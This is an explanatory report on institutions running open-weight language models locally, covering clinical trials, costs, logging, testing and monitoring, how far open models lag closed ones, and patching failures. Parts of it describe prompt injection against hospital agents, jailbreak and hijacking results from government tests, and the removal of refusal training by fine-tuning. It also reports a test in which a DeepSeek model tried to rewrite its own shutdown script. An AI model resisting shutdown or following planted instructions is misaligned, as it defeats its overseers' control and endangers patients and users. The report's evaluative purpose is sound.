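The team concluded that the model is safer when it reworks existing text than when it writes something new, such as a conclusion. That is plausible, but the numbers only weakly support it. Restructuring a CT report also starts from existing text, and one of the five people who used the model for it saw a critical error, about the same share as for conclusions. The best-rated task, translation, had only two users.

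Finding no critical errors also proves little with so few users. If a task had a one-in-five chance of showing each user a critical error during the week, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of five users saw one (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The table includes only errors that busy doctors noticed and remembered. The team lists this as a limitation, along with the short trial at a single hospital and the lack of an independent panel to check the answers blind. Omissions are probably the most undercounted type of error.

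The server wrote about 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and the radiologists rated its speed 7 out of 10. In the busiest hour they sent 40 requests, and at most two ran at once. Bonn now offers the system to more than 10,000 employees, but the trial is poor evidence of how it performs with that many users. The team suggests newer, smaller models, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which can run much faster on old hardware.

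### Who had to approve it

Five bodies inside the hospital had to agree, among them the board of directors, which provided the money. The data protection officer wanted an assessment of where patient data would flow and a 30-day limit on storing chats. The information security officer required a live audit. The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and that the hospital would not collect usage statistics to monitor staff.

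The compliance department decided that under the EU's AI Act the hospital was a deployer of the model and not its provider, so its duties concerned human oversight, disclosing AI-generated text and training. The Bonn hospital wrote a mandatory course, and no one can log in to the software without completing it.

According to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels also notified the Belgian medicines agency of its assistant as an in-house medical device. EU law lets hospitals build and use their own devices if they meet requirements on safety, performance and quality management. In the hospital's pilot with 28 physicians, a quarter of the 482 conversations were about what might be wrong with a patient. Bonn limited its system to text support, with no autonomous clinical decisions, although drafting a radiologist's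 conclusion comes close to diagnosis.

### An agent on a closed network

Bonn's team would like to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, on the same isolated design. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan already does. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run on the hospital's closed network since 14 September 2026. Staff attach files, and the model reads them, searches the hospital's manuals, runs code and returns charts or documents. The code runs in a sandbox, a restricted space that can reach the network only through a few prepared interfaces. The manuals are read-only.

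The two teams differ on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the model in text it will read. Bonn's researchers expect less of it on an isolated server, because an agent there would work with trusted internal data. But hospital records contain a lot of outside text, including scanned referral letters like those the Hokkaido system reads. Enda and colleagues accept that the model might follow a planted instruction, and limit the damage to the user's own conversation and files and any shared folders the user can write to.

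Staff can use the shared folders to save a procedure that worked as a "recipe" for colleagues, so a planted instruction that rewrote a department's recipe could affect everyone who used it. The potential harm will grow when the hospital connects the system to patient records, which it plans to do next. So far the team has tested the platform only with made-up patient data and has not studied its users.

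### Self-selected users in Magdeburg

University Medicine Magdeburg in Germany launched a local model in March 2025 and surveyed its users about two months later. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* reports that 98 of the 322 registered users replied, 91 of them with complete answers. Of those 91, 62.6% used the system at least once a week, and 44% said it saved them 30 minutes or more a week.

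People who like a tool are more likely to register for it, keep using it and answer questions about it. The researchers acknowledge that early adopters probably replied more often. They also offered free data storage to the three units that returned the most questionnaires, which may have brought in some less enthusiastic users.

The 57 people who reported using the system weekly make up 18% of everyone registered. Another 231 registered users did not reply, so the true share could be anywhere from 18%, if none of them used it weekly, to 89%, if all of them did. The share who would report saving half an hour or more is at least 12%. Only about a fifth of the 1,484 employees the hospital intended the system for had registered.

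Server logs would show how often people use a system, and a children's hospital in another study had them. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* found that 2,149 of about 15,800 employees had asked for access to its chatbot. A third of them never logged in, and another 14% logged in but never used it. 92 of the regular users who answered a survey reported an average productivity gain of 30%, but multiplying that figure by the number of accounts would greatly overstate the benefit.

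The Magdeburg survey is more useful for its complaints, because even satisfied users made them. Thirty-four of the 91 criticised the quality of the answers, and 12 mentioned false answers, such as invented references. Several wanted to upload PDF files or export to Excel, which the Hokkaido system can do.

### A ministry's private cloud

The UK's Department for Business and Trade handles confidential material such as trade negotiating positions. The department tried open-weight models with 15 users, who wanted to sort consultation responses, group the articles of trade agreements by topic and analyse parliamentary debates (Lambert, 2025, *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*).

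The department calls this self-hosting, but the models run on Amazon's servers, inside a virtual private cloud, a section of Amazon's network closed to the public internet. The department controls the model and its data. Amazon maintains the servers and could stop serving the department, for example if a US government order required it to. The weights would still be available elsewhere, so the department could move to another supplier's GPUs.

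Renting also avoids a large purchase before anyone knows how much staff will use the system. Lambert, a data scientist at the department, names cost as one of the biggest challenges, and several teams share the GPUs to keep it down. She reports positive feedback and no critical issues. However, she is a member of the team, and her account gives no figures for accuracy or time saved. The 15 users could also easily miss a fault that affects one request in a thousand.

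### Hardware, cost and staff

| Institution | Hardware | Model | Users | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn | 8 Nvidia A100 GPUs | DeepSeek-R1, compressed | 22 in the trial; now open to over 10,000 staff | Not reported |
| Magdeburg | 1 Nvidia H100 | Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 322 registered | €150 per million tokens |
| Saint-Luc, Brussels | 8 Nvidia H200 | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 1,028 over five months | $400,000 for the server |
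| Hokkaido | 8 Nvidia H200 | Kimi K2.6, about 1 trillion parameters | Not reported | Not reported |
| UK Department for Business and Trade | GPUs rented from Amazon | Open-weight models | 15 | Not reported |

Magdeburg's researchers put their cost at about ten times that of a public cloud service. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for a hypothetical busy hospital, where a $150,000 server would replace $900,000 a year in cloud fees. The estimates differ mainly in how heavily the server is used.

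Magdeburg assumed 25.3 tokens a second, 12 hours a day, on working days for two years. That makes about 550 million tokens, and the price of €150 per million implies a total of roughly €80,000. The speed appears to be for one answer at a time, but serving software can work on many at once. Hokkaido's server wrote 129 tokens a second for one user and 908 for 16 simultaneous requests. Magdeburg's cost per token would therefore fall if more people used the server at once, though a single GPU would probably gain less than Hokkaido's server did.

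Saint-Luc's users sent 20,225 messages in just over five months, or about 127 a day, compared with 648,000 requests a day in Zhang and colleagues' example. Even if each message had carried 20,000 tokens of records and produced a 1,000-token answer, the total would have cost about $1,200 at the GPT-4o prices that Zhang and colleagues used. Saint-Luc also uses its $400,000 server for coding diagnoses, training models and research, and estimates that a hospital could run a smaller assistant on hardware costing under $50,000. At this level of use, running a model on-premise gives a hospital privacy and control but doesn't save money.

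Electricity is a minor cost. Hokkaido's eight GPUs drew about 2.3 kilowatts under full load. Running them non-stop at that load for a year would cost around $5,000 at 25 cents a kilowatt-hour.

Staff probably cost much more, but the hospitals report little about them. Hokkaido credits six people in its medical information division with deployment, networking and operations, and a company helped build the application. Magdeburg's cost estimate leaves out ongoing maintenance, upgrades and security patches.

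### Monitoring without a vendor

OpenAI's staff can watch how the Department of War uses its models and update the classifiers. A hospital running a model on its own server has no outside company doing this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists the problem as unsolved. At the centre's workshops in 2025, one participant asked how to monitor a system in an air-gapped environment, and another asked how to review logs while preserving privacy. The report answers neither question. It also lists money and the difficulty of hiring AI specialists as barriers.

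More practical advice comes from Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in 2025. The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and the coalition develops good practice for medical AI. Their guidance is voluntary. For tools developed elsewhere, it tells hospitals to:

- name the people responsible for monitoring
- test the tool regularly and compare its output with known values
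- check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those for administration
- run an extra check when the model changes
- report errors to the hospital's leadership and the vendor.

The guidance assumes a vendor exists and advises settling in the contract who monitors what. A hospital that downloaded R1 has no such contract, so it should make a named member of staff responsible for following DeepSeek's releases.

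### What to log, and who may read it

A useful log lets engineers work out which change caused a fault and lets clinicians see what the model wrote. These needs call for different records:

| Record | What it helps to find | Contains patient data? | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the weights, serving software and system prompt | Which change came before a fault | No | IT staff |
| Time, length of input and output, error messages | Cut-off inputs, overload | No | IT staff |
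| Full prompt, attached records and answer | Omissions and false statements | Yes | Clinician |
| Files read and tools used by an agent | Wrong sources, planted instructions | Often | IT staff and clinician |
| Staff ratings and comments | Faults that users noticed | Sometimes | Clinician |

The records with patient data are the most useful for judging answers but also the most dangerous to keep. Bonn deletes chats within 30 days. If its model began leaving out allergies and a doctor noticed six weeks later, the first bad summaries would be gone. The hospital could keep the technical records for years, since they contain no patient data, and when a doctor reports a conversation, copy it into its patient safety incident system.

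The works council's condition creates a similar problem. A stolen password might show up as one account requesting hundreds of records at night, but counting requests by employee can look like monitoring staff. A hospital could agree with its council to have an automatic alarm count the requests and show security staff a name only when it goes off.

Saint-Luc studied its logs without having people read them. Its own model sorted conversations by purpose, using only the user's first message and the automatically generated title. This showed what doctors used the assistant for, but not whether its answers were right. To check that, a clinician who is allowed to see the records has to read some of them in full.

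A random sample keeps this manageable. If 2% of summaries have a serious omission, 50 summaries have a 64% chance of including at least one, and 150 have a 95% chance. But readers also miss omissions, and if the clinician catches only half of them, the chance of finding one in 50 summaries falls to about 39%.

### A fixed test set

The fixed set of made-up notes that helps detect changes in a hosted model also works for a local one, if the hospital reruns it at every change. Public scores are a poor substitute. Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, compared local models that pick out findings from dental notes. A model's results on a small trial of that task predicted its final performance better than its place on general leaderboards did. They also kept back 1,000 dentist-labelled notes for the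 final evaluation only. This matters because a test is no longer a fair measure once engineers have adjusted a prompt to pass it.

Hokkaido's test set has 180 questions about hospital manuals, billing rules and clinical guidelines, each with a reference answer. Enda and colleagues ran every question three times, because a model's answers can vary between runs. They compared an agent that searched the documents itself with a simpler system that gave the model the ten best matches from a single search. The agent got 97.2% right and the simpler system 81.3%. Most of the gap came from questions that required filtering or counting, such as finding every billing category that meets a condition. On these the agent scored 87.8% and the simpler system 16.7%, a weakness that a hospital could miss if it looked only at the average.

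The test's automatic grader gave 18 wrong verdicts, and one reference answer reproduced a mistake from converting a document. The development team wrote the questions, with first drafts from Anthropic's hosted Claude models, so the test may favour what the team had already thought of. Hokkaido could not have sent real patient records to Claude, so a test set for summaries would need invented patients. The hospital could also keep the model's answers about invented patients indefinitely and compare versions years apart.

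Suppose a hospital writes 200 invented charts, each with a drug allergy, and has the old and new models summarise them. The old model omits the allergy in 4 charts and the new one in 12, including 2 charts where both omit it. The new model therefore fails alone on 10 charts and the old one on 2. If the models were equally good, each of those 12 failures would be equally likely to come from either model, and 10 or more would come from the new one only about 2% of the time. The hospital should reject the new model or find out what went wrong. Testing both models on the same charts makes the comparison much more precise than testing each on different charts.

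Before changing models, Saint-Luc tests each candidate on public medical exam questions and on its own standard tasks. Physicians from several specialties, whom the hospital calls champions, then use the model in real work for a fixed period, and the hospital uses their feedback to decide whether to give it to everyone. The hospital records which model version produced each answer, so it can trace later complaints. The same tests should run after a change to the serving software or the system prompt. Ding, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology*, also recommend periodic retesting when the model stays the same, because treatment protocols change.

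### A route for reporting errors

Tests and samples miss faults that doctors find in daily work, so a hospital also needs an easy way for doctors to report them. Saint-Luc's assistant lets users rate each answer, pick a reason such as "omission" or "hallucination" and add a comment. The project team looks at reports as they arrive and reviews them all at a monthly meeting.

During the pilot, users rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). If they reported bad answers at the same rate, a fault would have to occur about 50 times before the hospital had a 95% chance of hearing about it. Doctors probably report obviously wrong answers more often than that and missing lines less often. Feedback declined further after the system opened to the whole hospital, and the researchers concluded that automatic monitoring has to supplement user feedback.

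User comments matter more than ratings. During the pilot, users reported four omissions in summaries, but only one report gave details. That report led to the discovery that the software connecting the assistant to the records had not indexed pathology results correctly, a fault that changing the model would not have fixed.

A single hospital also sees only its own cases. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend sending anonymised reports of AI errors to an independent body, such as one of the US Patient Safety Organizations, which collect confidential reports of medical mistakes. Hospitals that each run their own copy of R1 have no vendor to collect their complaints, so shared reporting may be the only way for them to find out that they have the same problem.

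## How far open-weight models lag, and how their safeguards compare

An institution that runs an open-weight model usually gets a weaker model than the best hosted one, with fewer safeguards. The size of both gaps depends on the task and on how testers measure them. The most detailed public measurements come from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has tested Chinese open-weight models since 2025.

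### CAISI's tests

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Of these four, only gpt-oss has open weights. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best.

The safety gaps were much wider. CAISI tested how easily AI agents could be hijacked through prompt injection. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8%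 for the American models. A hospital still running the original R1, from January 2025, had a less secure model than R1-0528.

That November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it only modestly better than V3.1. Kimi solved 56% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 63% for GPT-5. CAISI gave no hijacking or jailbreak results for Kimi, but it measured censorship. The model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A foreign ministry running Kimi on its own servers would get this behaviour with the weights, and would have to test for it in every language its staff use.

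CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fullest of the later reports. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
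| SMT 2025 | School mathematics competition | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench | Turning a known flaw into an attack | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 roughly matches the closed models on questions with short answers but falls well behind on long tasks. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't have trained on its problems.

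GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking far better than DeepSeek's 2025 models. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI planted in emails, calendar entries and documents worked on it. When an automated system invented new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open models but not as long as the American closed ones. Kimi K2.6, which Hokkaido University Hospital uses for its agent, was among the open models in CAISI's security and safeguard tests.

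GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. In these tests the American models had their vendors' classifiers switched on, while GLM-5.2 relied only on its training to refuse requests.

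In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the most capable American models 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

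### Whether CAISI's position colours the results

CAISI's job is political as well as technical. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In a November joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the spread of Chinese open models to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment and complained that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative.

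This probably influences which models CAISI tests and how officials describe the results more than it influences the scores. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had installed the model correctly. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In September 2025, it had reached the opposite conclusion about cost.

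CAISI downloads the open models and runs them without added filters on cloud servers it controls. A hospital that installs GLM-5.2 and adds nothing has much the same set-up, so the results apply to it directly. They may exaggerate the risk for customers of the Chinese companies' hosted services. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited Kimi K3, likewise found that the provider's filter and the framing of the test each changed safety scores several-fold.

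Other testers broadly agree with CAISI about safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, reports that refusals hardly hindered testing. V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, but complied after testers repeated the request a few times. Japan's AI Safety Institute has tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that the model was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor. Britain and Japan are American allies, but neither has much reason to skew its results in favour of American vendors.

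### Measuring lag in months

Estimating how many months one model trails another requires a single scale for models that took different tests. CAISI uses item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ converts any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

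CAISI scores models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI found that the best American model had been at V4 Pro's level about eight months earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with models only two months old.

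Estimates for a single model can vary almost as much. These all concern GLM-5.2:

| Who measured it | Kind of test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
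| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |

The last row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses a public index of AI ability. It counts the lag from the date a closed model first reached the open model's score. On the same index, Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of GLM-5.2.

The research group Epoch AI calculates that the best open models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 analysis. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The average gap grows to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

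The measured lag also depends on where the count starts. Suppose GLM-5.2 is as good as GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, and the first clearly better model was Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, it was 187 days behind if we count from GPT-5.2's release, or 131 days if we count from Opus 4.6's.

Epoch AI's overall estimate dates from May, and Epoch AI warns that it may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. The newest figure in its *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, covers only hacking and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The best open models in 2026 seem to lag by about four to eight months.

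### Adding up three lags

An institution's model can lag the most capable models for three reasons. It may be older than the best open model. It may have trailed the public closed models when it came out. Those closed models may themselves have trailed others that their developers had not released to the public. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, but the public got Claude Fable 5 only in June. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, a public model.

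The three can be added together if each begins when the previous one ends. For example, on 5 December 2026 a hospital might still be running DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, while a ministry runs GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026.

| | Hospital with R1 | Ministry with GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the installed model's release | 22.5 months | 5.7 months |
| Time by which it trailed public closed models at release | About 3 months | 6.1 months |
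| Time by which those trailed unreleased models | 2 months (assumed) | 2 months (assumed) |
| Total | About 27.5 months | About 14 months |

The three-month lag used for the hospital is Epoch AI's average for 2023 to October 2025, and the 6.1 months used for the ministry is the gap between GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2. The two-month figure is the wait between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. It is probably too low, since Anthropic must have had the model for some time before April. The gap to add to R1's age is how far R1 trailed when it came out, not today's four to eight months.

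An institution can control only the first row. The hospital could remove most of its lag by installing a newer open model, if its server can hold one. The ministry has much less to gain from updating, because nearly half of its 14-month lag comes from using open weights at all.

### When lag matters

For some work, an older model does almost as well as a newer one. In CAISI's Kimi report, the original R1 scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam that includes health questions, and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, R1 fixed 25% of the bugs and GPT-5 fixed 63%. The lag would matter little to a ward that asks short factual questions, but a lot to a hospital that wants an agent to work through tasks with many steps.

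Medical comparisons from 2025 fit this pattern. In *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*, Buckley, Crowe and colleagues tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on 70 difficult published cases. It listed the right diagnosis for 70% of them, against 64% for GPT-4. The difference is only four cases, and the GPT-4 answers came from an earlier study, so the closed model was older. In *Benchmark evaluation of DeepSeek large language models in clinical decision-making*, Sandmann and colleagues found that DeepSeek's models did as well as GPT-4o or better on 125 patient cases. Nowak and colleagues, at the Bonn hospital, found open models competitive with GPT-4o at extracting findings from chest X-ray reports.

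In all three studies, the model worked from a text that already contained the information it needed. The same is true of summarising and sorting documents, which make up much of what hospitals and ministries want from a local model. However, the studies compared average accuracy, and none shows that an open model leaves out a drug allergy as rarely as a hosted one.

Open models do less well on health questions that are vague or need a long, careful answer. OpenAI's HealthBench grades replies to realistic health conversations against criteria written by doctors. On the full test, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%, close to the 59.8% of o3, a closed model then less than four months old. On the hardest conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 30%, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss, scored 46%. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, but it had no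 obvious reason to make its open model look bad.

Open models also lag at understanding images. In September 2026, they were about seven months behind on an Epoch AI test that asks about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A hospital that wants a local model to read scanned forms or images should compare it with a hosted model first.

Lag also affects safety when newer models have better safeguards. An agent that reads referral letters from outside is exposed to hijacking, so the difference in hijacking resistance between R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 is a strong reason to update, even if the old model writes good summaries.

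### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The US military wants to shorten the wait between a model's release and its use. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Department's AI office to arrange with vendors to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He made this a main criterion for choosing which models to buy, in the same strategy memo that required "any lawful use" terms.

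Thirty days is short by the Department's own record, since its unclassified version of ChatGPT received approval 203 days after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026, about one every six weeks. An agency that took 30 days over each would have the newest model for about two weeks before the next one appeared.

The target covers only the delay between release and use, not the models that vendors hold back. It also leaves less time for the acceptance tests, which are the Department's main protection against a faulty or restrictive new version. A hospital has no military rival, so it can usually wait three months and test properly, unless the new version fixes a fault that could hurt patients.

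### Why nobody can push a fix to downloaded weights

A downloaded model has no connection to its developer. The developer can publish corrected weights, but it generally doesn't know who has the old file and cannot make anyone delete it.

UK AISI regards the loss of control over released weights as permanent. This is manageable for a well-run hospital, which wants the fixed version, but someone using the model to write malware will keep the old copy.

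Developers therefore have to do their safety work before release. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on its hosted service in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen list the protections Z.ai added: screening of risky requests, monitoring, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is built into the weights that users download. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 reflects this difference by requiring separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights, so a model may be approved for hosting but not for release. American policy has been slower to deal with this. A voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for hacking risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's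 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse dangerous requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Someone who holds the weights can make refusals less likely again by training the model further on examples where it complies. CAISI notes that other methods exist and says its own figures on misuse are therefore a lower bound.

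In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service. They also found that training on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals by accident. A hospital that trains an add-on to write discharge letters in its own style could weaken the model's safeguards without knowing. After every round of training, it should rerun its clinical tests and a set of requests that the model ought to refuse.

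### Guard models that run locally

An institution can replace some of the safeguards a vendor runs around its model by running a guard model on its own servers. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight guard models under the name gpt-oss-safeguard, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The smaller one fits on a single good graphics card.

Most guard models learn fixed categories of harm from thousands of labelled examples, and changing the categories requires retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the institution writes its own rules in plain language and sends them with the text to be checked. The model reasons about whether the text breaks a rule, then gives a verdict and an explanation. A children's hospital could write: "Flag any answer that gives a drug dose for a child without mentioning the child's weight." If the rule flags answers to pharmacists' ordinary questions, the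 hospital can reword it the same day.

OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger model managed this 46% of the time and the smaller one 44%, slightly better than GPT-5 at 43%. Accuracy on individual policies is higher than these scores. With five policies, for example, a model that got each one right 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Even so, a guard that is wrong about one policy in seven would miss many harmful answers and block many harmless ones, so the hospital needs to measure both kinds of error on its own examples before letting the guard block anything.

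OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complicated risks. It also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning takes time and computing power. On a busy server, gpt-oss-safeguard competes with the main model for the same graphics cards. A hospital could screen everything with a small, fast filter and send only the doubtful cases to gpt-oss-safeguard, a staged approach that Anthropic uses on its own service.

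With a local guard, a hospital can respond to a new jailbreak almost as well as a vendor can, without changing the main model. But it lacks the vendor's knowledge of what attackers are doing elsewhere, so a hospital with 300 users may learn of a new jailbreak only when someone tries it there.

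## Late patches, faulty updates and flaws in model-serving software

A hospital that runs its own model must also maintain the operating system, drivers and serving software it runs on. Hospitals and ministries have maintained their own computers for decades, and three large failures give some idea of how well they would maintain AI systems. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit English hospitals that had not installed a two-month-old patch. In July 2024 an automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' computers. In July 2025 attackers broke into document servers through flaws that the latest update had only partly fixed.

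### WannaCry and the uninstalled patch

In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locks a computer and demands a ransom, spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and some other services. Another 46 trusts suffered disruption, in some cases because they shut down their own systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 GP practices. On the evening of 12 May, the day the attack began, a security researcher triggered a kill switch in the program, which stopped it from locking more machines.

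Microsoft had released a patch in March. On 17 March, eight weeks before the attack, NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, asked trusts to install it, and it asked again on 28 April. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the patch would have protected them.

The auditors found that the Department of Health had no formal way to learn whether trusts followed the alerts, and that NHS Digital could not order a trust to act. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and all of them had failed. Infected trusts tended to be large, and some told the auditors that they found it hard to combine IT systems after a merger or to maintain many versions of Windows at once.

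About 5% of NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer patched. Some copies were in medical equipment such as MRI scanners, which generally only the supplier could update. A hospital that buys an AI server as a finished product from a contractor could likewise end up with serving software that its own staff cannot patch.

The auditors also pointed out that properly managed firewalls would have protected trusts whether or not they had installed the patch. A private network did not by itself protect trusts, since WannaCry also spread over N3, the network that connected NHS sites.

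NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,500 appointments because of WannaCry. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital records from infected and uninfected trusts. Infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients a day in the week of the attack, and the lost activity was worth £5.9 million. The researchers found no difference in emergency department deaths, but they call mortality a crude measure of harm, and it would not capture a delayed cancer referral. The government estimated about £19 million in lost output, plus £73 million to recover data and restore systems.

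### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent it new detection rules that crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew them at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the rules did not fix machines that had already crashed, so staff had to repair each one by hand.

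CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that had 21 fields, when Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read a 21st value. One of the July rules had a specific condition there. Falcon tried to read the missing value, went past the end of its data in memory, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because the test rules also had a wildcard in that field. A separate program that checked new rules was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values.

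Many CrowdStrike customers had reason to think they were safe from a faulty update, because they could stay one or two versions behind the latest Falcon release. That setting did not cover detection rules, which CrowdStrike treated as configuration data and sent to everyone at once. Pinning a hosted model leaves a similar gap, as Anthropic's customers found in August 2025, when the servers running the models changed but the model names stayed the same. A vendor's classifier updates are even more like the detection rules, because they are small and frequent and the vendor can install them in a hurry.

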